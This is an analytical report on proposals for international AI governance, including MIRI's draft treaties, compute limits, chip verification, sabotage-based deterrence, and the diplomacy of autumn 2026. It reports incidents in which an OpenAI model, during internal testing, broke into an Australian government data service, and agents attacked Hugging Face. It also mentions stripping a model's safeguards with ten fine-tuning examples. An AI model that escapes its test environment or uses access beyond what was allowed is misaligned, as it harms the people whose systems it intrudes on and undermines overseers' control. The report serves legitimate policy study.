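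| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | None | Nobody | None |
| Certification of states | A state fails to adopt or enforce agreed rules | An international certifier | Loss of trade in chips and AI products |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The risk from a model is unacceptable | A network of safety institutes | An order to pause development |
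| MIRI's coalition draft | Training above a computing limit, or other banned work | The United States and China jointly, but any member may use force | Loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage or attack |
| MIRI's agency draft | The same | A majority of a 15-member council, but any member may use force | The same |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | A rival seems close to dominating others through AI | Each rival for itself | Sabotage |

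The treatment of non-members varies just as much. The Council of Europe's convention places no obligations on them, while a certification scheme would restrict trade with them. Under MIRI's agency draft, members would by default refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make such chips. Members would also need the agency's permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Non-members that tried to build superintelligence would face the same use of force as members that did so.

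### Limits on training and control of chips

MIRI's drafts measure training by the number of computing operations. A developer could train freely below 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, it would need approval and monitoring. Above 10^24, it could not train without an exemption, such as one for medical technology or self-driving cars. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of an existing model.

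These limits are low. The upper one is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could legally train its equal. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, one chip needs

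10^22 ÷ (0.5 × 9.89 × 10^14) = 20 million seconds

or about 5,600 hours, to reach the lower limit. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, a training run costing $17,000 would already need international approval.

Other proposals set their first limit anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, according to Scholefield and colleagues' review. This ten-thousandfold range reflects uncertainty about how much computing makes a model dangerous. MIRI's staff chose low numbers because they think setting a limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

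A fixed limit would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. MIRI's drafts therefore restrict research as well. In the agency draft, the restricted subjects include more efficient training methods, faster AI chips and approaches to AI other than machine learning. The agency could ban work on any of them, and members would then have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching it.

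To enforce the limits, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility. The agency draft gives them 120 days to do so and submit a register of the chips, which they must update at least every 90 days. They must give 14 days' notice before transferring any chips, and inspectors must certify the destruction of broken ones. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off.

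Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to give up their chips. Running at half speed, such a cluster would take four years to perform 10^24 operations but only 15 days to perform 10^22, so compliance with the duty to report smaller runs would depend largely on honesty.

### Who would run the system

The two MIRI drafts distribute power very differently.

| | Coalition draft | Agency draft |
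|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Council decisions | Consensus, so either founder can veto | Mostly by majority, with no veto |
| Other bodies | A technical body | A conference of all members and a technical secretariat |
| Approval of a monitored training run | American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing | Silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time |
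| Approval of a challenge inspection | Both founders | A majority of the council |
| Changes to the treaty | The council decides | All members must accept |

In both drafts, the head of the technical staff could lower a computing limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would let the staff act without waiting for governments if a new training method suddenly made the old limits unsafe.

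The coalition draft reflects the power of the United States and China in AI more realistically than the agency draft, but it is less useful for constraining them. Under it, either country can block an inspection anywhere, including on its own territory, whereas no country can veto a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The agency draft removes this veto on paper, but it would let a majority of 15 states send inspectors into an American or Chinese military laboratory, which neither government seems likely to accept.

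The coalition draft partly compensates for the veto by letting the two powers check on each other. Its technical body must share everything it learns with both, and each promises not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of surveillance. Each would comply mainly because the other could resume large-scale training if it broke the treaty. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow worked in a similar way.

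### Force against members and non-members

Article XII of both drafts authorises "protective actions" against anyone developing superintelligence or about to start. These include cyberattacks on a training project, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A government should normally try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. It must publish its reasons, name its targets and state when it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for regime change.

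Any member may act alone on credible evidence, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. In the coalition draft, the council would need consensus to condemn an action, so the United States and China could each block a ruling against their own attacks. Other members promise not to retaliate against a lawful action.

The grounds for using force are broad, because both drafts presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An unauthorised training run of 2 × 10^24 operations, half the computing used for DeepSeek-R1, could therefore qualify, although an airstrike would hardly be proportionate.

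Members would have consented to this conditional right of intervention by joining, but a treaty cannot create duties for non-members without their agreement. The drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. Very few would accept that a training run is such an attack, particularly if experts disagreed about whether the model could harm anyone. The clause on force against non-members would therefore give attackers a political justification but probably no legal right.

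A member could leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked after leaving. These terms are a response to North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty, although a government prepared to defy the rules might keep its chips. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

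### One secret training run, from suspicion to response

Suppose a company in a smaller member state of MIRI's coalition fills a disused factory with 5,000 smuggled H100s. That number is plausible, because by December 2025 American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in eight months (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). That amount would buy about 5,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give. Running at half speed, the chips would pass the legal limit in less than five days.

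The first hint might come from sales records that don't match the country's register, an unexplained rise in the factory's electricity use, or an engineer who comes forward. The draft bans retaliation against whistleblowers, overrides their confidentiality agreements, and requires members to offer them and their families asylum.

A government that receives this information can question the host state, which must acknowledge the query within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the government can ask for a challenge inspection. The United States and China must both approve the inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for their decision. Once they do, the host state must open the site within 24 hours to inspectors approved by both it and the accuser. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.

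If the United States and China agreed immediately, inspectors could be inside the factory about six days after the first question. That is fast for a treaty, but the chips could do another 1.3 × 10^24 operations in that time. The company could also send the finished model abroad over the internet, because the rules for the waiting period cover people and vehicles but not data.

If inspectors confirm the breach, the two powers can order the host state to give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. A cooperative government would probably close the factory itself. If the host state refused to let inspectors in, other members could cut off its chip supply or sabotage the cluster, and they might bomb it.

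Whether the council would act depends heavily on which country is involved. It seems fairly likely to act against a small state without a powerful ally, because neither founder wants a third country to overtake it. If China or the United States protected the state, the council could not order an inspection or even rule that a breach had occurred. Other members would have to choose between doing nothing and using force on the basis of their own intelligence.

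### Safety institutes as judges

Scholefield and colleagues would use a computing limit only to select models for closer examination. Auditors would check each model above the limit, along with the developer's security and risk management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. This approach copes better with new training methods, because the institutes would judge what a model can do as well as how much computing it used. It would also let developers build large models that passed.

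The trigger, however, depends on tests that scientists do not yet trust. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way in which a model might cause harm. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A worrying result is also hard to interpret. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, points out that a model that answers biology questions well will not necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would persuade sceptics, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

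Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, any doubt about the tests favors the developer. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a global limit on computing, instead want developers to provide evidence that their models are safe. With current methods, a strict version of that rule could stop nearly all frontier development, which would bring the conditional treaty close to MIRI's ban.

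The institutes also belong to governments, so an American official who wanted to pause an American model would need the backing of an administration that might want the model finished. A network could make a biased judgement more visible by publishing each institute's findings, but it would still depend on the host state to stop the developer.

### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of an AI project to verify, because sales leave records, and large data centres need substations and give off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 10,000 H100 chips are generally recognisable from the air. They suggest that inspectors also visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

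Smaller sites are a more serious problem than this suggests. A thousand H100s draw about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, a load that is easy to hide in an industrial area. Running at half their peak speed, they would reach the MIRI drafts' limit of 10^24 operations in 23 days. A developer could therefore break the limit with a tenth of the number of chips that satellites can reliably detect. Finding sites that small would depend on sales records, informers and espionage.

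Inspectors at a declared site have to find out what the chips are doing. The operator could keep a log of its computations and let inspectors rerun a random sample of them on their own machines. If the results matched, the log would probably be an accurate record of what those chips did. Different hardware can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so inspectors would have to decide how much variation to accept.

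Inspectors could also look at the traffic between chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less. The agency draft would let inspectors restrict the connections between chips so that large-scale training became impractical. But in some newer methods a model produces many answers and learns from the best ones, so much of the training looks like ordinary use.

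Security features inside the chips might one day report such activity automatically. Scher and colleagues do not expect current chips to withstand tampering by a determined state, and owners can refuse to install tracking software, so Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access. Baker and colleagues also found much of the technical equipment unready. Their 2025 study was cautiously optimistic, but it considered only projects that use thousands of advanced chips.

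Restrictions on research would be the hardest to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. Inspectors could interview many of them, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A large secret project would have trouble hiring unnoticed, but a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape detection, and they could make the computing limits obsolete.

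### How fines affect the decision to join

The basic deterrence condition assumes that a developer or state is already subject to the rules. If it can choose whether to join, a heavy penalty may discourage it from joining, because inspectors sometimes mistake compliance for a violation.

Let S be the penalty and G the gain from secretly cheating. A cheater pays the penalty with probability p, which combines detection, a decision to act and its execution. An honest member pays it by mistake with probability q. Membership is worth B after the cost of following the rules, and staying outside is worth zero. The expected results are then

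honest member: B − qS

secret cheater: B + G − pS

Honesty pays better than cheating if (p − q)S is greater than G. It pays better than staying outside if B is greater than qS. Provided that p is greater than q, the penalty must therefore satisfy

G ÷ (p − q) < S < B ÷ q

The figures below are invented, with G at 10 and B at 2.

| Situation | p | q | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
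|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.02 | 56 | 100 |
| Better detection | 0.30 | 0.02 | 36 | 100 |
| Fewer false findings | 0.20 | 0.01 | 53 | 200 |
| More false findings | 0.20 | 0.05 | 67 | 40 |

In the last row no penalty works, because one large enough to deter cheating would drive honest members away. Better detection lowers the penalty needed without discouraging anyone from joining. Fewer false findings of cheating make countries more willing to join and to comply. Spending on accurate inspection may therefore do more for a treaty than raising the maximum fine.

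Membership is also worth more when more rivals accept the same limits. Suppose B equals 5s − 1, where s is the share of the world's frontier computing power that the treaty covers and verifies. If the penalty is 60 and q keeps its starting value, joining is worthwhile only if s is above 0.44. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent. On those figures, a treaty without the United States could cover at most about a quarter, which is below the required share.

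The founders could also make staying outside the treaty worse. If losing access to chips lowered an outsider's payoff by 2, the highest acceptable penalty at the starting point would rise from 100 to 200. MIRI's drafts use this method, which is much less effective against a country that makes its own chips. The model also treats each decision as a single gamble with known odds, which governments seldom face.

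### Deterrence through sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would tolerate a rival gaining a decisive advantage through AI, or risking the loss of control of a system that endangered everyone, and that it would sabotage the rival's project. Expecting this, each state would hold back from a bid for dominance.

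The threatened responses escalate in steps. Spies would first gather information on the project, and hackers might then quietly corrupt a training run. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the data centre or its power supply, first by cyberattack and finally with missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain these steps to each other in advance and build large data centres far from cities. It argues that the major AI powers are already in this situation, whether or not they have announced it.

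The idea avoids some weaknesses of a treaty. No council has to vote, so no country can veto enforcement, and the threat can work between the United States and China. Each also has a selfish reason to carry it out. But because each state would act in its own interest, the threat does not enforce any agreed safety standard. A state would attack the project it feared most, which might belong to a careful rival, and ignore a reckless project that posed no strategic threat.

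Detection is a serious weakness. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but neither a rival nor the developer itself might know that a training run was about to produce something decisive. A breakthrough could come from a better method, which satellite images would not show. Governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late, but acting on weak evidence could mean attacking a harmless project. Fear of sabotage would also encourage states to hide and disperse their data centres, making detection even harder.

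Sabotage might only delay a project if the developer had copies of the model elsewhere, so a rival might have to attack repeatedly. Each attack on a nuclear-armed state would risk retaliation, and the victim could mistake an attack on a power station for the start of a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that cyberattacks let a state act below the level of war and that clear communication lowers the risk. Their answer is reasonable for a slow contest in which both sides can see what is happening, but less reassuring if a lead of a few weeks seems decisive.

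The protective actions in MIRI's draft treaty would also let any member sabotage a project it fears. The treaty would add an agreed limit, inspectors and a promise not to retaliate. These should reduce mistakes, because a state could ask for an inspection before attacking. They would help least in a dispute between the two founders, since either could block the inspection.

### The case against global limits

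Critics worry first about who would hold the power. Under MIRI's coalition draft, a French hospital group could need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors to train a medium-sized medical model. It would have to show its code and data to coalition officials, and the coalition's technical body could not withhold information from either the American or the Chinese government. Governments could also use the lists of researchers and their control of chips against domestic opponents.

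Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some of these dangers, but argue that the present course is worse because perhaps one to ten people in a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon and believe that someone could control it. Readers who doubt either have less reason to accept it, because the treaty would concentrate power to prevent something that might never happen.

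The lost benefits are also uncertain but could be large. A halt lasting decades would delay any advances that more capable general models might bring to medicine, science and the economy. MIRI's drafts let people keep using existing models and permit exemptions for safe, specialised systems, but the ban on more efficient methods would also make many of those systems more expensive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these losses and think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction outweighs them. Their argument depends on that probability and on whether the treaty would lower it.

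Countries with little computing power object to restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They depend on these models because they can seldom train large ones of their own. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. If governments restricted open-weight models without providing an alternative, users would have to rely on foreign companies or turn to unofficial sources that nobody supervises.

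Gomes supports this with evidence of chip smuggling and with a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that people evade bans at work, but that is weak evidence that states would evade a treaty. His argument also applies more to limits on access than to limits on training, since a country that cannot train a frontier model loses little when others are forbidden to train one. It would lose more from the ban on efficiency research, because that research might eventually have let it train one.

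Gomes also argues that any treaty based on limiting computing, such as a ban on large training runs, would do almost nothing to prevent the misuse of existing models. Researchers removed a commercial model's safeguards by training it on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, which no computing limit would detect. He would instead build safeguards into the hardware that runs the models, overseen by an international institution similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This would keep models widely available, but it relies on the same unproven chip technology as verifying a ban.

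Finally, states would not comply equally. A secret project is harder to hide in a country with a free press, independent courts and employees who can resign and talk to journalists. A closed state could punish informers, and an offer of asylum would do little for engineers who cannot leave. If one side could cheat more easily, the other would be restraining itself for nothing. Supporters can answer that mutual inspection reduces this difference, and that secrets have leaked from closed states before. But the United States and China would both need to accept that answer, and MIRI's staff themselves expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

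## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and how governments responded

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government data service. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. No international body had the power to investigate either intrusion or penalise the company. Governments responded that autumn with two declarations, a Security Council briefing, a summit in Barbados, and an agreement between the United States and China to warn each other of serious incidents, but none of these created a penalty.

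### The two intrusions

The Australian system, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, provides figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the model gained access to the system during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual patient records had been accessed. Australia learned of the intrusion in September, about three months later, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October. Australian officials can examine their own server logs, but OpenAI holds the instructions it gave the model and any record of the model's reasoning.

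Hugging Face hosts AI models and data that developers around the world share. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. Hugging Face is based in New York, so American police and courts had jurisdiction over both companies. The Medicare case is a better test of cross-border enforcement, because the victim was a foreign government.

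### What Australia could do

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code already makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, and it can apply to conduct abroad that has a result in Australia. But the prosecutor must prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. As in British law, this is hard to prove when an agent chose the intrusive steps itself.

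A company can be treated as having intended an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated it. Prosecutors could therefore strengthen their case by showing that managers expected agents to leave the test environment and let the exercise run anyway. Most of the evidence would be in OpenAI's files in California.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. To turn this into a fine, Australian federal law allows five "penalty units" for each month, and up to five times the total for a company. At A$330 a unit, the rate in June 2026, the largest fine for one offence is

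24 × 5 × 5 × A$330 = A$198,000

Even if detection and conviction were certain, a fine of that size would hardly deter OpenAI. Australia's Privacy Act allows civil penalties of A$50 million or more for serious breaches, but it protects only personal information. If the model accessed no patient records, as OpenAI's statement suggests, the Act would probably not apply.

Australian police could ask the United States for evidence. The two countries have a treaty on assistance in criminal cases, and both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires its members to help each other investigate hacking. American officials would still have to collect the evidence, and the convention lets a government refuse a request it thinks would harm its security or other essential interests. A parliamentary committee is in a weaker position because it can't compel a witness in California to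 attend.

Australia has more power over OpenAI as a customer and a market. The government could stop buying the company's services. Parliament could also require every developer that sells in Australia to report an intrusion within days or face a large fine, and prosecutors would not have to prove that anybody intended the intrusion. Such a law would cover only future incidents, and Australia's market of about 28 million people gives it much less influence than the European Union has.

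### Why no international body could act

Australia also had little basis for a claim against the United States. OpenAI was not acting for the American government, so its conduct does not count as the government's under the rules on state responsibility. The International Court of Justice held in the 1949 Corfu Channel case that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights, but nothing public suggests that American officials knew about the Medicare intrusion while it was happening.

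Even with a stronger argument, Australia could not have taken the United States to the court without US consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1985, during the Nicaragua case.

The Security Council can investigate any situation that might endanger international peace. An intrusion into a statistics service would probably not qualify, and the United States could veto an investigation. The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses the technology but has no right to examine a company's systems. The European Commission can question OpenAI about models on the European market, but Australia has no right to make the Commission do so.

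Australia therefore had national laws that were hard to apply and no international investigator to turn to. Poorer countries would be worse off because they might not notice an intrusion at all. Low-income countries have six incident response teams, compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

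### What governments agreed in the autumn

The five initiatives below took place within nine weeks. Both declarations stayed open for signature, which is one reason published counts of their supporters differ.

| Initiative | Supporters at launch | Latest known supporters | What it contains | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20 states and the European Commission | 32 states and the Commission | Requests for testing, incident reporting and study of a new institution | None |
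| Security Council briefing, 23 September | No text to sign | No text to sign | Statements to the 15 members | None |
| US–China channel and dialogue, 25 September | 2 states | 2 states | Warnings of serious incidents, and talks on risks and benefits | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | 6 states and 10 companies | 18 national leaders and 11 AI company leaders | Promises on testing, disclosure, shutdown and incident reporting | None |
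| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | No text to sign | No text to sign | Discussion of a voluntary UN framework | None |

### The call for a new institution

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the first declaration as leaders gathered for the annual UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

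The signatories called on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They did not name an authority that would require the testing. They called on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

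The last request is the most ambitious. It would have an international body call a meeting when a model crossed the threshold. The signatories did not propose letting the body inspect a developer without permission, stop a training run or impose a fine. Such a body might raise the chance of detection, which is one part of the deterrence condition, but someone else would have to impose the penalty.

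Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was among the first to sign, in the same month his country learned of the Medicare intrusion. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed at the launch.

### The Security Council's briefing

Two days later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council on risks from their own industry. The briefing created no obligations for the companies or their host state. At the same meeting, the United States rejected any global scheme to control superintelligence, so a binding resolution was unlikely to follow.

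The briefing did have some diplomatic use, because the leaders who signed the Paris Call in November cited it as part of the groundwork for their commitments.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron held a video meeting on 9 November with about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part, according to Arab48, but the United States did not sign the resulting declaration.

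The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories at launch, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Hugging Face also signed, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked it. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one company, Japan's Sakana AI. By 20 November the UN counted 17 states and ten developers, and by the Bridgetown summit three days later there were 18 and 11. China, Google and Meta had not signed in the first days, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

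Signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

Developers also promise to have ways of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Covering internal use is important because the Medicare intrusion happened during an internal exercise, and rules that begin at a model's release would have missed it. But developers keep control over shutdowns. The declaration gives no foreign government the right to order one and does not specify what would oblige a developer to carry one out.

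The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing ways to report serious cyberattacks and losses of control, and they agreed to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadline for reporting, so OpenAI could have signed it in May, told Australia in September and argued that it had complied.

The strongest phrase in the declaration is a promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but the competent national authorities set or recognise those standards and oversee compliance. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the main authority would be American, so enforcement depends largely on the United States, which has not signed. European regulators could already act under their own powers without the declaration.

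The published versions also differ over verification. The French text (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026) and the Dutch text list verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian text omits it. Canada may have published an earlier draft, since its page seems to have gone up about an hour before the French one. The list is in the introduction of all three versions, so the difference has no practical effect.

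*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French campaign group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. That is a fair description of the text. Macron's later proposal to tie market access to the declaration's principles would add a penalty, but other signatories have not committed to it.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They left military uses of AI off the agenda and planned only pledges and calls to action, with no negotiated text.

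The summit's main subject was UN Secretary-General António Guterres's proposed framework for managing AI risks, which he has asked governments to agree on within a year. Countries would use it to build their own safety institutions, which would help them test foreign models and respond to intrusions. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the framework before the summit as neither a treaty nor regulation, and it would not give countries power over a developer abroad.

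Finland's transport and communications ministry described the summit's main message as human-centred, well-governed development with more evenly shared benefits, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Its minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call. Neither statement mentions a decision to create the institution proposed in that call.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

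American and Chinese officials first discussed AI during trade talks in September, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the two sides. On 25 September Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, and the next exchange is due in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

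The two governments described the arrangement in similar terms, but China called it the China–US AI Dialogue and the White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence". Bessent said the channel would let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. As of mid-November, neither government had published what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

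If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese power network during a test, China might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and Washington would need to show quickly that nobody had ordered it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Christopher LaRoche raises this kind of case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He considers a hotline a step in the right direction but says it is unclear how either side would reassure the other.

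A hotline of this kind helps governments manage a crisis but does not enforce a standard. It could stop an accident from becoming a conflict even if the developer paid nothing and changed nothing. If the governments kept records of what they reported, those records could also serve as evidence for later enforcement.

Some Chinese commentators want firmer rules. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the Chinese and US governments should agree on which incidents to report, how soon, and what to do if one side fails to report. It also called for shared definitions of a major risk and a serious loss of control. A participant in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to make progress on specific issues in November.

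### Whether the November exchange took place

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the dialogue would include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting's published results covered other subjects.

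Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This appears to go further than a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But the specific agreement rests on Bessent's account. In its summary, China promised more cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own summary, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. According to China's state news agency, Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, a broader and vaguer aim (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

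The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that a separate session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. It is unconfirmed whether the session took place, and neither government appears to have published a result by early December. The presidents are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

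The November diplomacy reportedly produced an understanding about military AI, but it does not bind commercial developers. There is no public sign that the two governments agreed on when to use the incident channel or on a test that models must pass.

### What the different parties want

#### The United States

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected "global governance of AI". The United States still signed the summit's declaration, as did China, Russia and the European Union. Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) explains that the declaration has no legal force and focuses on access to computing power, internet connections and training.

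These decisions are consistent. The Trump administration accepts voluntary statements and direct dealings with China, but it refuses to give an outside body authority over American developers. It argues mainly that slowing them down would help China. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

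Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, but after Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He could have meant national rules, which would not conflict with his administration's rejection of global ones.

#### China

China's government speaks more favourably of international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and its official statements on the dialogue with the United States give equal weight to AI's risks and benefits. The Yuyuan Tantian commentary also argued for full Chinese participation in AI discussions and a voice for more countries. But China was not among the first signatories of the September call or the Paris Call, and it does not appear to have offered foreign inspectors access to Chinese developers. Its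 support for a global body is therefore weak evidence that it would accept enforcement against Chinese companies.

#### Smaller states

Smaller states have demanded that developers be liable for the harm they cause and that governments have the right to switch off dangerous systems. The Paris Call gives them a weaker version of both. Its signatories "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but the Call creates no right to compensation. It leaves the power to switch off a model with the developer.

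Many of the same countries fear missing out on AI's benefits, and Bridgetown had a separate session on access and languages. Enforcing safety standards can conflict with keeping that access. A country whose hospitals or schools rely on a foreign model would disrupt them by switching it off, and a developer might leave a small market that threatened it with heavy liability. Both problems would be smaller if many countries adopted the same rule.

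#### Developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have accepted some outside oversight by signing the Paris Call. They may be sincere, because a careful developer benefits if its rivals have to run the same tests. They also gain from the legal certainty the declaration mentions, and from a single set of rules instead of many national ones.

In the text, developers support outside testing only "as appropriate" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. Much of the rest resembles what leading companies already do or what European law already requires of them, so the commitment is shallow in the sense that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom applied to treaties.

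### How much political will this shows

Governments want to talk about AI safety. Leaders of 135 countries raised concerns about AI at the UN in September, up from three in 2017. More than 30 governments went further in the September call, but they committed only to exploring international verification.

There is much less evidence that governments are willing to enforce standards. Most signatories of the two declarations have no frontier developer of their own, so a strict rule would have little effect on their industries. The United States and China would bear most of the burden, and neither has agreed to let anyone else penalise its companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

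Governments have not agreed on a penalty after nine weeks, but they still could. Formal negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention lasted about twelve years. It is more informative to look at easy, low-risk steps, such as defining an incident, naming a contact point and setting a deadline for warnings. A government could agree to all three without slowing its developers or revealing how their models work.

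In a comparable case from the nuclear industry, the Soviet Union at first did not tell other countries about the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect that October. It requires a state to inform other countries "forthwith" if an accident on its territory may send significant radiation across their borders. The convention has no fines or inspections, but it is binding, and both the Soviet Union and the United States signed it.

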